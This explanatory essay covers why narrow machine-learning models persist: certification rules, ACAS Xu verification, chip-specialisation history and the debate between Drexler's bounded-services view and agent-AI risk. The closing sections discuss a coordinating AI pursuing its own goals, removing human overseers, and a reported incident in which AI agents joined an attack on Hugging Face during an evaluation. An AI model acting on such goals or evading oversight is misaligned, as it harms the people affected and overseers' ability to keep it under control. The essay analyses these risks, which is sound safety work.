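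For conventional software, aviation regulators accept evidence about how engineers wrote and checked the code. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, developers must trace every function to a documented requirement and show by testing that the software meets it. Developers can't trace the individual parameters of a neural network to requirements in this way.

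The other way is to combine parts that fail independently. If a learned system and a separate monitor each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Each part would need only 300,000 hours of testing. But the parts may not be independent. Fog, for example, could cause both to fail if they rely on the same camera.

### Formal verification of ACAS Xu

Engineers can sometimes prove that a network behaves correctly instead of testing a sample of its behaviour. The best-known example uses ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that recommends carrying on or turning weakly or strongly to the left or right. One version stored its decisions in a table of more than two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes.

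Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It has six hidden layers of 50 units and about 13,000 parameters. Every hidden unit computes max(0, *z*), where *z* is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant.

Guy Katz and colleagues used this simple formula in 2017. If the sign of each *z* is known, the network reduces to linear equations, which a standard solver can handle. But 300 hidden units have 2^300 combinations of signs, about 2 × 10^90, which is too many to try. Their program, Reluplex, searches for an input that breaks a stated rule, and it fixes a unit's sign only when it has to. If it proves that no such input exists, the rule holds for every input in the specified range.

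One rule was that the network must not advise the drone to carry on if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Katz and colleagues proved that all 42 networks covered by this rule obey it within set ranges of distance, angle and speed. Another rule concerned the score a network gives to carrying on when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The researchers proved that 41 of the 45 networks obey this rule, but the program ran out of time on the other four. They also found an encounter in which one network broke a rule about keeping its advice consistent.

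The proof gives assurance that no amount of random testing can, but it covers only the rules somebody wrote down. It doesn't show that the sensors are accurate or that the drone will turn fast enough. Later tools can check much larger image networks, usually for small changes to a particular picture. Language models are difficult to check partly because of their size, and also because nobody has found a way to express "gives sound medical advice" as numerical limits, the way "directly ahead and approaching" can be expressed as limits on five numbers.

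### Aviation: rules still in draft

EASA has not finished its specifications for machine learning. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general standards to particular parts of aviation. In the meantime, according to its 2023 roadmap, EASA applies its guidance papers to individual certification projects through special conditions.

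Work on an industry standard is also slow. Since 2019, a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been working on a standard for developing aircraft systems that use machine learning (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE). SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target of 31 December 2026.

The drafts call for evidence that a system performs its intended function within its declared domain, including evidence about the training data. They don't set a maximum number of parameters. EASA sorts AI into four levels by how the system shares work with people, from automated information gathering to operations with little or no human intervention.

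Developers could still reasonably infer that they should avoid general models. EASA's proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves generative AI and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In June 2026 EASA issued a further guidance draft that addresses reinforcement learning. Aircraft programmes last many years, so engineers have good reason to choose a method with detailed standards already proposed. The proposal doesn't ban general models, though, and EASA's 2026 conference included research on language models.

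General models may be easier to introduce on the ground than in the aircraft. EASA suggests that a tool may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently checks its output. A language model could therefore draft test documents for engineers to verify, even if it could never be used to control the aircraft.

### Medical devices: approval for an intended use

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a medical device for a particular intended use. Makers bring most moderate-risk devices to market by showing substantial equivalence to an existing device with the same intended use. The maker of a new detector of bleeding in brain scans can cite an older detector, but a system that answers any question about any scan has no obvious predecessor, so its maker faces a longer route to market.

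Updates used to be a particular problem for machine-learning devices, because a significant change could require another application. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, how the company will collect data, retrain and test the model, and what could go wrong. For example, a plan might allow a company to retrain a brain-bleed detector for a new brand of scanner, provided it still finds at least 95% of bleeds. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application. But the plan must keep the device within its intended use, so it can't turn the detector into a general radiology assistant.

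The FDA also regulates generative AI according to its intended use. It normally doesn't regulate a chatbot sold for general conversation, but the same model sold to diagnose rashes would be a medical device. In November 2024 an FDA advisory committee devoted its first meeting to generative devices, whose open-ended outputs are hard to evaluate before sale. A year later the committee discussed generative devices for mental health.

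The change plans exist so that companies can update their models. A frozen model simplifies the evidence, but the FDA does not require a frozen model trained for one disease.

### Road vehicles: a voluntary specification

The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. A manufacturer following it works out what the AI must do for the vehicle to be safe, defines the range of inputs, and shows that the training and test data cover that range. The manufacturer then combines the evidence into a safety argument and monitors the vehicles in use. The specification is voluntary unless a contract or regulation makes it compulsory.

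A single large network that handles pedestrians, signs and lanes can in principle satisfy ISO/PAS 8800, which doesn't require a separate network for each. The safety argument will probably be harder to write than it would be for separate networks, each with its own requirements and tests.

American law is even looser. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which include no general driving test for software. Safety is also easier to demonstrate statistically than in aviation. Americans die in crashes at a rate of roughly one per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it does better. Waymo had driven more than 200 million by 2026, but its software changed many times over that distance, and a fatal crash of any kind would raise the number of miles required.

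### Bank credit models: reasons for a refusal

For fifteen years, American banks followed federal guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. In April 2026 three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which calls for a clear statement of purpose, testing, validation (usually before first use) and continued monitoring. It also advises extra analysis before a bank uses a model for a new purpose. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for not following the guidance, but they can still act against it for breaking a law or for unsafe practices.

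A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing rapidly. The guidance therefore applies to a bank's tree-based fraud models but not to its chat assistant. It asks banks to choose suitable controls for whatever it leaves out, so the exclusion doesn't mean that banks shouldn't use language models for credit or that no rules apply to those models. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many of the details themselves.

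In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners. It covers generative and agentic systems in uses including credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. OCC (2026) points out that a simple rule-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The framework sets no new requirements, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*.

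Lenders do have a binding duty to tell refused applicants why. Under the official commentary in CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. No particular method is compulsory. One acceptable method compares the applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed:

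| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Length of residence | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| Income | 30 | 28 | None |

The lender would give missed payments as the main reason, and perhaps length of residence as another. It needn't explain why either factor matters.

A language model that read the whole application could write a fluent reason for refusing it, but that reason might not be what drove the decision. A lender could avoid this problem by having the language model copy income figures from payslips and using a scorecard to make the decision and supply the reasons. The duty to give reasons therefore favors models with a fixed list of inputs, but it doesn't require them. A large network with fixed inputs could also comply if the lender had a sound way to identify the main factors.

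The bureau has withdrawn some of its guidance on this duty. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists a 2022 circular on refusals by complex algorithms, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) also lists a 2023 circular on refusal notices. The withdrawals did not repeal the duty, which comes from law and regulation.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

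The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep technical documents and logs, allow for human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also assess the system against these requirements before selling it. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law.

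The Act lists judging a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use of AI, but it expressly exempts AI that detects financial fraud. The high-risk duties therefore can't explain why a bank keeps a small model to screen card payments for fraud.

The Act mostly leaves aviation and road vehicles to their own safety laws, but lawmakers must take its high-risk requirements into account when they update those laws. EASA wrote its 2025 proposal partly for this reason.

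The Act also covers general models used in high-risk jobs. A company that adapts a general-purpose system for credit scoring can take on the provider's duties. Like the FDA, the Act allows for planned changes, since an update that the provider foresaw and assessed at the start doesn't count as a substantial modification. A company may find a general model harder to document, but the Act doesn't forbid using one for these jobs.

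### Cases against the regulatory explanation

Rules don't always keep models narrow, since some regulated products use large ones. In 2025 the radiology company Aidoc announced FDA clearance for software that flags rib fractures on CT scans and is built on CARE1, its foundation model for such scans. In January 2026 it announced another clearance, for a product that flags more than ten urgent conditions. Well over a thousand AI devices have FDA authorisation, so a few examples don't show that foundation models are common, but they do show that the FDA will accept one when the maker names the findings it detects. However, CARE1 is a domain foundation model, not a general-purpose one.

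Driving systems use larger models but provide weaker evidence about regulators. Tesla's release notes for its 2024 driver-assistance software describe a single end-to-end network that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets. A human driver remains responsible, and no federal agency had to approve the network before Tesla released it. Waymo's driverless service provides better evidence because state regulators had to permit it. It runs on a model distilled from a larger one.

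Regulation may still slow the replacement of narrow models. A hospital supplier with an authorised detector might have to submit a new application if it switched to a different design, even if the new model were better. A bank that replaced a credit model would also have to validate the new one. These requirements favour the model already in use, which is usually a narrow one today but could be a large one in ten years.

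There seems to be no public count of companies that dropped a general model because of a rule. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June 2026 that examiners were asking banks how they used AI in lending, but were not yet prescriptive. The examiners were especially concerned that AI systems might do or access more than intended.

### A learned controller with a fallback

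Engineers also restrict learned systems when no safety regulator has to certify the model. In 2018, Google and its AI company DeepMind described a system that controls the cooling of several Google data centres. Every five minutes, it collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different settings would affect energy use, and the system chooses the settings that should use the least energy without breaking safety limits.

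The learned system discards low-confidence actions, and the data centre's own control system checks the remaining settings again before applying them. If the learned system breaks a limit or loses its connection, conventional rules take over, and an operator can take over at any time. Because the conventional controller can run the cooling alone, Google didn't have to prove that the networks would never fail.

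Google reported energy savings of about 12% at first and around 30% after some months of operation. These are the company's own figures and don't come from a randomised test. The engineers kept the system within tighter limits than it needed, accepting smaller savings in return for reliability.

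## The history of general and special-purpose chips

Engineers have been choosing between general and special-purpose chips for much longer than companies have been choosing between general and narrow models. A general-purpose processor can run any program, while a special-purpose chip does a few kinds of calculation faster or with less power. Neither kind has replaced the other, so their history is not a reason to expect narrow models to disappear. The balance between the two kinds of chip seems to depend largely on how fast general-purpose chips are improving.

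### The wheel of reincarnation

In 1968 T. H. Myer and Ivan Sutherland described a problem they ran into while designing a processor for a computer display. Early displays plotted one point at a time, and the screen went black whenever the main computer stopped plotting to do something else. Engineers therefore added simple hardware that read a list of points from memory and kept them lit. Next they let the hardware reuse part of a list, to draw the letter A in several places, for example. Then they added arithmetic so that it could calculate the points of a line.

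By this stage the display hardware was practically a general-purpose computer, and it was busy calculating. The obvious improvement was to add a simple unit to keep the points lit, which is how the process had started. Myer and Sutherland call this "a never-ending cyclical process" and name it the wheel of reincarnation (quoted in Crawshaw, 2015).

Graphics processors (GPUs) later became more general and then gained new special-purpose units, as the wheel predicts. The first graphics cards only accelerated graphics, according to *Using Graphics Processors for Parallelizing Hash-based Data Carving* (2009), but later ones used the same programmable units for shapes and for pixels. In 2006 Nvidia introduced CUDA, which let programmers run other kinds of calculation on its GPUs, and it later added tensor cores, which multiply the grids of numbers in neural networks (*Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured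 Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures*, 2025). *Neural Rendering and Its Hardware Acceleration* (2024) describes an Nvidia chip that combines general cores with tensor cores and others for tracing rays of light.

The wheel doesn't turn at a regular speed, though. In 2023 the programmer Rob Pike wrote on a mailing list that its bearings seemed to have been "rusted solid" for about a decade. In a reply in the same discussion, *Origins of the frame buffer device*, segaloco (2023) similarly observes that nearly all displays now rely on the same kind of massively parallel processor. Tensor cores haven't become general-purpose computers either.

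### Makimoto's wave

In 1987 Tsugio Makimoto, an engineer who had joined Hitachi's chip division in 1959, noticed that the industry seemed to switch every ten years between standard and custom chips. Many customers buy the same standard chip, while engineers design a custom chip for one customer or use. *Implications of Makimoto's Wave* (Makimoto, 2013) extends the pattern to 2027.

| Period | Direction | Typical products |
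|---|---|---|
| 1957–1967 | Standard | Interchangeable transistors |
| 1967–1977 | Custom | Chips for calculators and watches |
| 1977–1987 | Standard | Microprocessors |
| 1987–1997 | Custom | Application-specific chips |
| 1997–2007 | Standard | Chips that customers configure themselves |
| 2007–2017 | Custom | Smartphone chips, such as Apple's A5 |
| 2017–2027 (forecast) | Standard | Dense, highly flexible chips |

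Makimoto compares the industry to a pendulum. Custom chips offer better performance, lower power use and a lower cost per chip, while standard chips have lower upfront costs, reach the market sooner and are easier to adapt. If the industry goes too far in one direction, customers start to miss the benefits of the other. This explains why preferences might swing, but not why each swing should take ten years.

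The record fits the timetable only loosely. The first three periods were over, or nearly over, when Makimoto noticed the pattern, so they don't count as successful predictions. The next two do, but he calls the configurable chips of 1997–2007 "standardized in manufacturing but customized in applications", so they could have fitted either a standard or a custom period. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) also reports that general-purpose processors dominated the market until at least the mid-2000s, including throughout a decade that Makimoto classed as custom.

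Makimoto expected custom design to become too expensive for many uses in the current decade. AI has instead produced a wave of special-purpose chips, but many of them are GPUs, which Nvidia sells to a wide range of customers. Makimoto would presumably call a GPU standard because it has many buyers, whereas Thompson and Spanuth call it specialised because it speeds up only some kinds of calculation. The cycle depends too much on such definitions to be a good basis for predicting anything about models, but Makimoto's list of customers' competing demands is still useful.

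### When a special-purpose chip pays

Thompson and Spanuth's explanation is economic and has no fixed period. A special-purpose chip pays if enough people use it to cover its design cost and its advantage lasts long enough. If the chip is *a* times as fast as a general-purpose chip, and general-purpose chips double in speed every *d* years, they catch up after *d*·log₂(*a*) years. A tenfold advantage therefore lasts about 6.6 years if general-purpose chips double in speed every two years, and about 33 years if they double every ten.

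They compare chips with electric motors. In the 1910s the Hamilton-Beach Company sold a universal home motor for $11.50 that could drive different household appliances. If motors had improved as quickly as computer chips later did, one cheap design might have become powerful enough for everything from a fan to a blender. They didn't, and manufacturers now give each appliance its own kind of motor.

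Thompson and Spanuth's full model compares total performance for the same money, instead of asking when one chip overtakes the other. Let *T* be the number of years for which the price of one special-purpose chip would keep a buyer supplied with general-purpose ones. If general-purpose chips improve by a fraction λ each year, and *r* = ln(1 + λ), the special-purpose chip is the better purchase when

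*P_s*/*P_u* ≥ (e^(*rT*) − 1)/(*rT*).

The left side is the special-purpose chip's initial speed advantage. The right side is the average speed of the general-purpose chips over the *T* years, relative to their speed at the start. Producing more special-purpose chips spreads the design cost and lowers their price, which shortens *T*. With a design cost of $30 million, a manufacturing cost of $50 per chip and a new general-purpose chip every four years, Thompson and Spanuth get these minimum volumes:

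| Speed advantage | General-purpose chips improve 48% a year (2000–2004) | General-purpose chips improve 8% a year (2008–2013) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 chips | 15,000 chips |
| 10 times | 167,000 chips | 27,000 chips |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 chips | 81,000 chips |

The direction of the result is convincing, but the size of the drop is less so. At a volume of 27,000, each special-purpose chip costs about $1,160 and each general-purpose one $100, so *T* is about 46 years, which is longer than anyone keeps a chip. If buyers replaced the special-purpose chip after five years and compared performance per dollar, the slowdown would cut the minimum volume for a tenfold advantage from about 85,000 to about 31,000, a drop of nearly two-thirds instead of five-sixths. The 8% figure may also be too pessimistic for some uses. On a standard test of computing speed, which ignores price, the yearly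 improvement fell from 52% to 22%, and at 22% the original model gives a minimum of about 74,000 chips.

Software adds to the cost of switching. Adapting a program of 100,000 lines to a special-purpose chip costs about $1 million at Thompson and Spanuth's estimate of $11 per line. This discourages users from moving to such chips and, once they have moved, from going back. Every customer who leaves general-purpose chips reduces the money available to improve them, so a slowdown in their improvement can reinforce itself.

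### Google's TPU and chips with a model built in

Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) fits the economic model well. In 2013 Google estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would need twice as much data-centre capacity, so it designed a chip that could run only neural networks. According to Thompson and Spanuth, experts put the fixed cost at tens of millions of dollars. Google claimed a gain equivalent to seven years of ordinary chip progress, which is elevenfold with doubling every two years. Few other companies could have used enough of the chips to justify the cost.

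The TPU is a specialised chip, but it can run neural networks for many purposes, including large language models. A special-purpose chip can therefore help general-purpose models spread.

Taalas, a Toronto company, takes this much further. Its HC1 chip permanently stores the parameters of one language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, in its circuits. Most AI chips spend a lot of time and energy moving parameters from memory to the parts that do the arithmetic, and the HC1 avoids this. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, Taalas claims about 17,000 tokens a second per user, compared with roughly 1,900 on a chip from Cerebras, the previous leader for that model. Nobody had published independent tests by March 2026, and the reported advantage over Nvidia's processors ranges from 48 to 74 times.

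This speed comes with less flexibility. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, notes that the model dated from July 2024, so it was 19 months old when the chip was announced. Small add-on matrices can adjust the model's behaviour, but running a different model requires a new chip. ETN's *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea* describes the approach as best for well-defined tasks that rarely change, such as those in industrial equipment.

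AMD, a large chip maker, announced in August 2026 that it would buy Taalas (SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026)), so it evidently sees a market for chips with AI models hardwired into them. It expected to complete the purchase in the fourth quarter if regulators approved (Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026)).

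Chips like the HC1 could weaken one argument for narrow models, which is that language models are too slow for some tasks. A 50-token answer normally takes too long for a card payment, but at 17,000 tokens a second it would take about three milliseconds, plus the time to read the prompt and send the data. An old model with eight billion parameters would then be fast enough to check payments for fraud, though it may not be good at detecting it.

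### The hardware lottery

Chips also influence which models researchers develop. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but general-purpose processors were badly suited to the large matrix multiplications these algorithms required. They later found that GPUs, developed for graphics, could do many of these multiplications at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

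An idea poorly suited to current chips can struggle in the same way. Hooker describes capsule networks, an unusual design for recognising images, which ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. She acknowledges that it's hard to say how much good research has been lost like this, because nobody can observe how an idea would have done on different hardware.

The hardware lottery now favours transformers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed for transformers could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, even if those would be better in the long run. Makers of unusual chips have to adapt too. Extropic, whose Z1 chip computes with random signals, had mostly worked on other kinds of model for its hardware. Its *Z1T* (2026) presents transformer-like models for the Z1 because transformers account for so much of the demand. The company claims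 these models use less than a hundredth of the energy that GPUs need, but outsiders have not confirmed this.

The chips affect narrow models too. Kuaishou's OneRec, whose design resembles a language model's, used far more of its processors' capacity than the older ranking model did. Such designs may therefore owe part of their recent success in recommendation to how well they fit the chips. Gradient-boosted trees are less exposed to this pressure because they run cheaply on ordinary processors.

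### Applying the argument to models

Thompson and Spanuth's argument about chips can also be applied to machine learning models. If general-purpose models improve quickly, a company that builds a narrow one may lose its advantage before it recovers the cost, so it does better to use a general model. More narrow models are worth building when that improvement is slow.

How long a narrow model keeps its cost advantage depends on how fast the price of general models falls. Between late 2022 and late 2024, the price of matching GPT-3.5's performance halved about every 2.8 months. At that rate, a narrow model that costs a tenth as much to run as a general one would lose its advantage in about nine months. The fraud trees in the earlier payment example cost about 1/14,000 as much to run as GPT-6 Sol, so their advantage would last just over three years. If prices halved every two years instead,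 the two advantages would last about 6.6 and 27 years.

These periods are probably too short. The best general models have fallen in price more slowly than that, and some of the fall comes from cheaper computing, which also makes narrow models cheaper to run. Only improvements that help general models more than narrow ones reduce the gap.

The history of chips also suggests that general and specialized models could coexist. According to Thompson and Spanuth, general-purpose processors took up less than 20% of the area of an iPhone chip in 2018. Circuits for graphics, motion and neural networks filled much of the rest. A general model that calls a fraud model or a forecaster as a tool would combine the two in a similar way.

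### How models differ from chips

The comparison fails most clearly where a narrow model's advantage comes from private data. A general-purpose chip can do any calculation that a special-purpose one can, given enough time and memory, but a general model without access to a bank's records can't make up for the missing data by running longer. Its rate of improvement therefore doesn't show how long the bank's model will keep its advantage.

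A general model can also help to build a narrow model that competes with it, by labelling data, acting as a teacher or writing the code. The history of chips offers a partial parallel. Engineers design special-purpose chips on general-purpose computers, and Makimoto lists better design software among the forces that favour custom chips, but a processor can't train a cheaper chip to imitate it the way a language model can train a small classifier. Progress in general models can therefore favour both general and narrow models. If it halves both the price of using a general model and the cost of building a narrow one, the break-even volume stays the same, provided that the narrow model costs almost nothing to run.

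Software is also much cheaper to remake than silicon. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and she cites a rule that a chip is worth making only if its use will last more than three years. Stripe can train a new fraud model in less than two hours. A bank doesn't have to predict the progress of general models years ahead, because it can build a narrow model now and replace it if a general one becomes better. Narrow models are therefore less risky to build than special-purpose chips, but also easier to abandon.

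This difference may be shrinking for chips like the HC1. ETN's *Hårdkodad AI med galen prestanda* reports that Taalas and its manufacturer need two months to put a new model into silicon, because they change only the metal layers. Two months is far too slow for a fraud model that needs retraining every week, but it might be fast enough for a factory that has made the same bottle cap for ten years.

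## Implications for the services picture and frontier AI risk

Narrow models have kept many of their jobs, and people who worry about powerful AI agents might find this reassuring. The reassuring argument goes like this:

1. Most deployed machine-learning systems are narrow.
2. Firms deploy what is competitive, so bounded systems must be competitive.
3. Advanced AI will therefore consist mostly of bounded services.
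4. The risk from unified agents is therefore smaller than many writers fear.

The argument's starting point is roughly true if you count models or predictions, but not if you count computation. The later steps are weaker, and the conclusion about risk doesn't follow even if everything before it is right.

Deployment figures cover only jobs that narrow models can do. A bank has a fraud model because fraud detection was already a prediction problem. No narrow model was ever a candidate for writing the bank's software or negotiating with its suppliers. If the bank starts using a coding agent, the agent takes over work from programmers, and the number of narrow models stays the same. Counting narrow models therefore can't show how bounded systems would compare with agents at the jobs agents are good at.

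### Foundation models and shared costs

The forum post that called for an update to Drexler's model uses invented figures to show why foundation models make it wasteful to train from scratch for each task. If automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, ten tasks cost $10 trillion. If a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but ten cost only $1.009 trillion. Little would be automated until somebody paid for the general model, and then automation would spread quickly.

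On this view, a few rich companies would supply the base models for most of the economy, and a fault in one base model could reappear in every service built on it. The post still predicts some specialisation, because a small model adapted to one task is cheaper to run. A compressed model might be enough for translation, while an AI chief executive would need to be as general as possible.

Production systems fit this account best where the work involves text. Preply's grammar model and the document reader OCRia-1 both began as general-purpose Qwen models. But the payment foundation models and the largest ad rankers were trained on private records, and a language model added little to YouTube's recommender. So far, developers have spread the cost of base models over many language tasks, but not over most prediction from logs and tables.

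Drexler accepted much of the criticism in 2023. He wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas a single language model could translate, summarise and write code. He also conceded that language models had significantly weakened his argument that a general agent would be too complicated because it would pack so many abilities into one system. But he replied that general models can still fill focused roles, since companies fine-tune and prompt them to do particular jobs.

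The reply is fair, but it makes narrow models less relevant to his case, since a single language model doing every job would fit that case just as well.

### Competition between services and agents

AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the report with Drexler and responded to it in *Comments on CAIS* (2019). His main objection is that a powerful service is hard to make safe on its own, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

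Ngo thinks many tasks don't split neatly into parts. For example, while writing his comments on Drexler's ideas, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. An AI system might still have modules, but he expected modules that people specify, or can even understand, to be outperformed by structure that the system learns for itself.

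Experience in production partly supports him. Waymo replaced its separate perception modules with fewer, larger models, and a single network at Yandex did the work of a whole ranking cascade. In both cases, learned connections replaced ones that engineers had designed, which is evidence against dividing work into many small services. However, the larger systems still do one bounded job. Merging the stages of a music recommender doesn't make it better able to run a company, so these cases aren't evidence for open-ended agents.

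Ngo also worried about whatever coordinates the services. It would need broad knowledge of the world and would have to carry out long-term plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them. Firms would also have reasons to replace people. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategy, a firm has little reason to keep them, and it might end up with one system under orders to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

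Yet Ngo was broadly sympathetic to the idea that AI services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. He thought Drexler's model might describe the early steps well but not the most dangerous period. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a more sympathetic guide, suggests resolving such conflicts by limiting the scope of one of the models, which is roughly what Ngo does.

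Drexler and Ngo both expected plenty of services in the early years, so finding narrow models in 2026 does little to decide between their views. Suppose Drexler's view implied a 95% chance that narrow models would still be common by now, and Ngo's implied 85%. By Bayes' rule, finding that they are common would multiply the odds in favour of Drexler's view by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely would now give Drexler's about 53%.

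The pseudonymous essayist Gwern goes further than Ngo in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI gives people information and leaves the action to them, as a route planner does, while an agent AI acts for itself, as a self-driving car does. Gwern expects agents to outcompete tools, partly because people are slow. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a decision takes, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. A trading program whose human overseer causes half the delay can become at most twice as fast. A firm therefore gains more from removing the overseer as the AI improves.

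Pressure to automate an action does not always create pressure to build an agent that plans. Banks removed people from ordinary card payment approvals long ago, and they needed only a fraud score and a fixed threshold to do it.

Gwern also argues that agents learn better, because they can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by imitating human games and became superhuman by playing against itself. He adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent with enough data to learn when acting is useless can always decline to act and do exactly what a tool does.

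The proof leaves out running costs. A coding agent that only returned fraud scores would cost far more to run than decision trees. Narrow models persist mainly where that cost difference matters or where the firm has data that nobody else has. Gwern's argument is strongest where neither is true.

Language models complicate the argument about learning. Drexler points out that they acquired broad knowledge from fixed text, with little or no learning through action. Gwern emphasizes how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict text. Both observations seem right. Together they suggest that a developer can build a knowledgeable system without making it an agent, but may then need little extra work to turn it into one. AI companies have good reason to do that work. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that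 users want agents, and that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents anyway.

### How wide a service needs to be

In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (Overcoming Bias, 2019), the economist Robin Hanson compares this dispute to an old one about companies. He recalls that Marx and Engels expected a few giant firms to eventually run everything, but most scholars now disagree. A firm does better to make something itself when the work needs close coordination with its main decisions or is hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise, smaller firms that buy from one another tend to be more efficient.

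Hanson distinguishes lumpy innovation from lumpy tasks. Innovation is lumpy if progress comes in a few big advances. In another post on Overcoming Bias, he cites research showing that most of the value of innovation usually comes from many small advances. Tasks are lumpy if splitting a wide range of work among separate services would be very inefficient. He thinks Drexler's critics expect tasks to be very lumpy and ignore what people have learned from running firms and writing software.

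Recommendation is a small test of how broad an efficient system can be. Single networks can replace cascades, so one system can efficiently do more than engineers once assumed. But its scope still seems limited to one company's data, and nobody has found a reason to merge a music feed with a fraud model. Language models are harder to reconcile with Hanson's view, because one model handles translation, programming and legal questions. His analogy may also fail for advanced AI. Big firms are inefficient partly because managers can't follow what thousands of employees are doing, whereas copies of one AI system might coordinate much more easily.

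Drexler's later work is largely about how to keep highly capable AI systems under control. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes intelligence as a resource that people can organise, much as institutions organise large projects. Planning teams propose alternatives, decision-makers choose one, and separate units carry out tasks with fixed budgets. This is how people can send a spacecraft to the Moon even though no one person understands the whole project. AI systems could fill many of these roles, with some proposing plans and others competing to find flaws in them. In Drexler's view, a component that has to finish a job on time and within budget has no reason to accumulate power, because using extra resources counts against it.

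Drexler sees support for this in the spread of systems that combine several models. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* he writes that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". But a system with many parts can still behave as a single agent. A coding agent might call a search engine, a testing program and three smaller models while it pursues one goal for hours. Drexler's safety argument depends on whether that goal has limits, which we can't determine by counting components.

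He also describes his later work as an analysis of options, not a forecast, which makes it hard to test against deployment data. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, questions whether even humans are truly general and urges AI developers to specialise. This advice is also hard to test against deployment data, because developers might ignore it even if it is good.

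### Why the most capable systems matter most

Even if Drexler is right about almost every system in use, the risk from agents could still be high, because a catastrophe needs only one system that can cause it.

If ten general agents each had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, and 990 narrow models had no chance of causing one, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, even though 99% of the systems were narrow. Adding narrow models until there were a million would raise that share to 99.999% but leave the chance of disaster unchanged. These figures are invented, and real failures wouldn't be independent, but adding harmless systems wouldn't remove the danger in a more realistic example either.

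For some risks, the typical system is the right one to study. The number of unfair loan refusals, for instance, depends on how all the lenders' models behave. The risk of losing control of an AI system depends instead on what the most capable systems can do, what their operators let them do and how well anyone can contain them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation the month before. The number of fraud models running at the world's banks made no difference to that incident.

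Services could still reduce the risk indirectly. Drexler argues that they make agents less valuable by doing the same work in another way. This argument depends on the two competing for the same jobs, and a better fraud model gives a bank no reason to cancel its coding agents. In 2023, Drexler still thought that somebody would probably build general agents.

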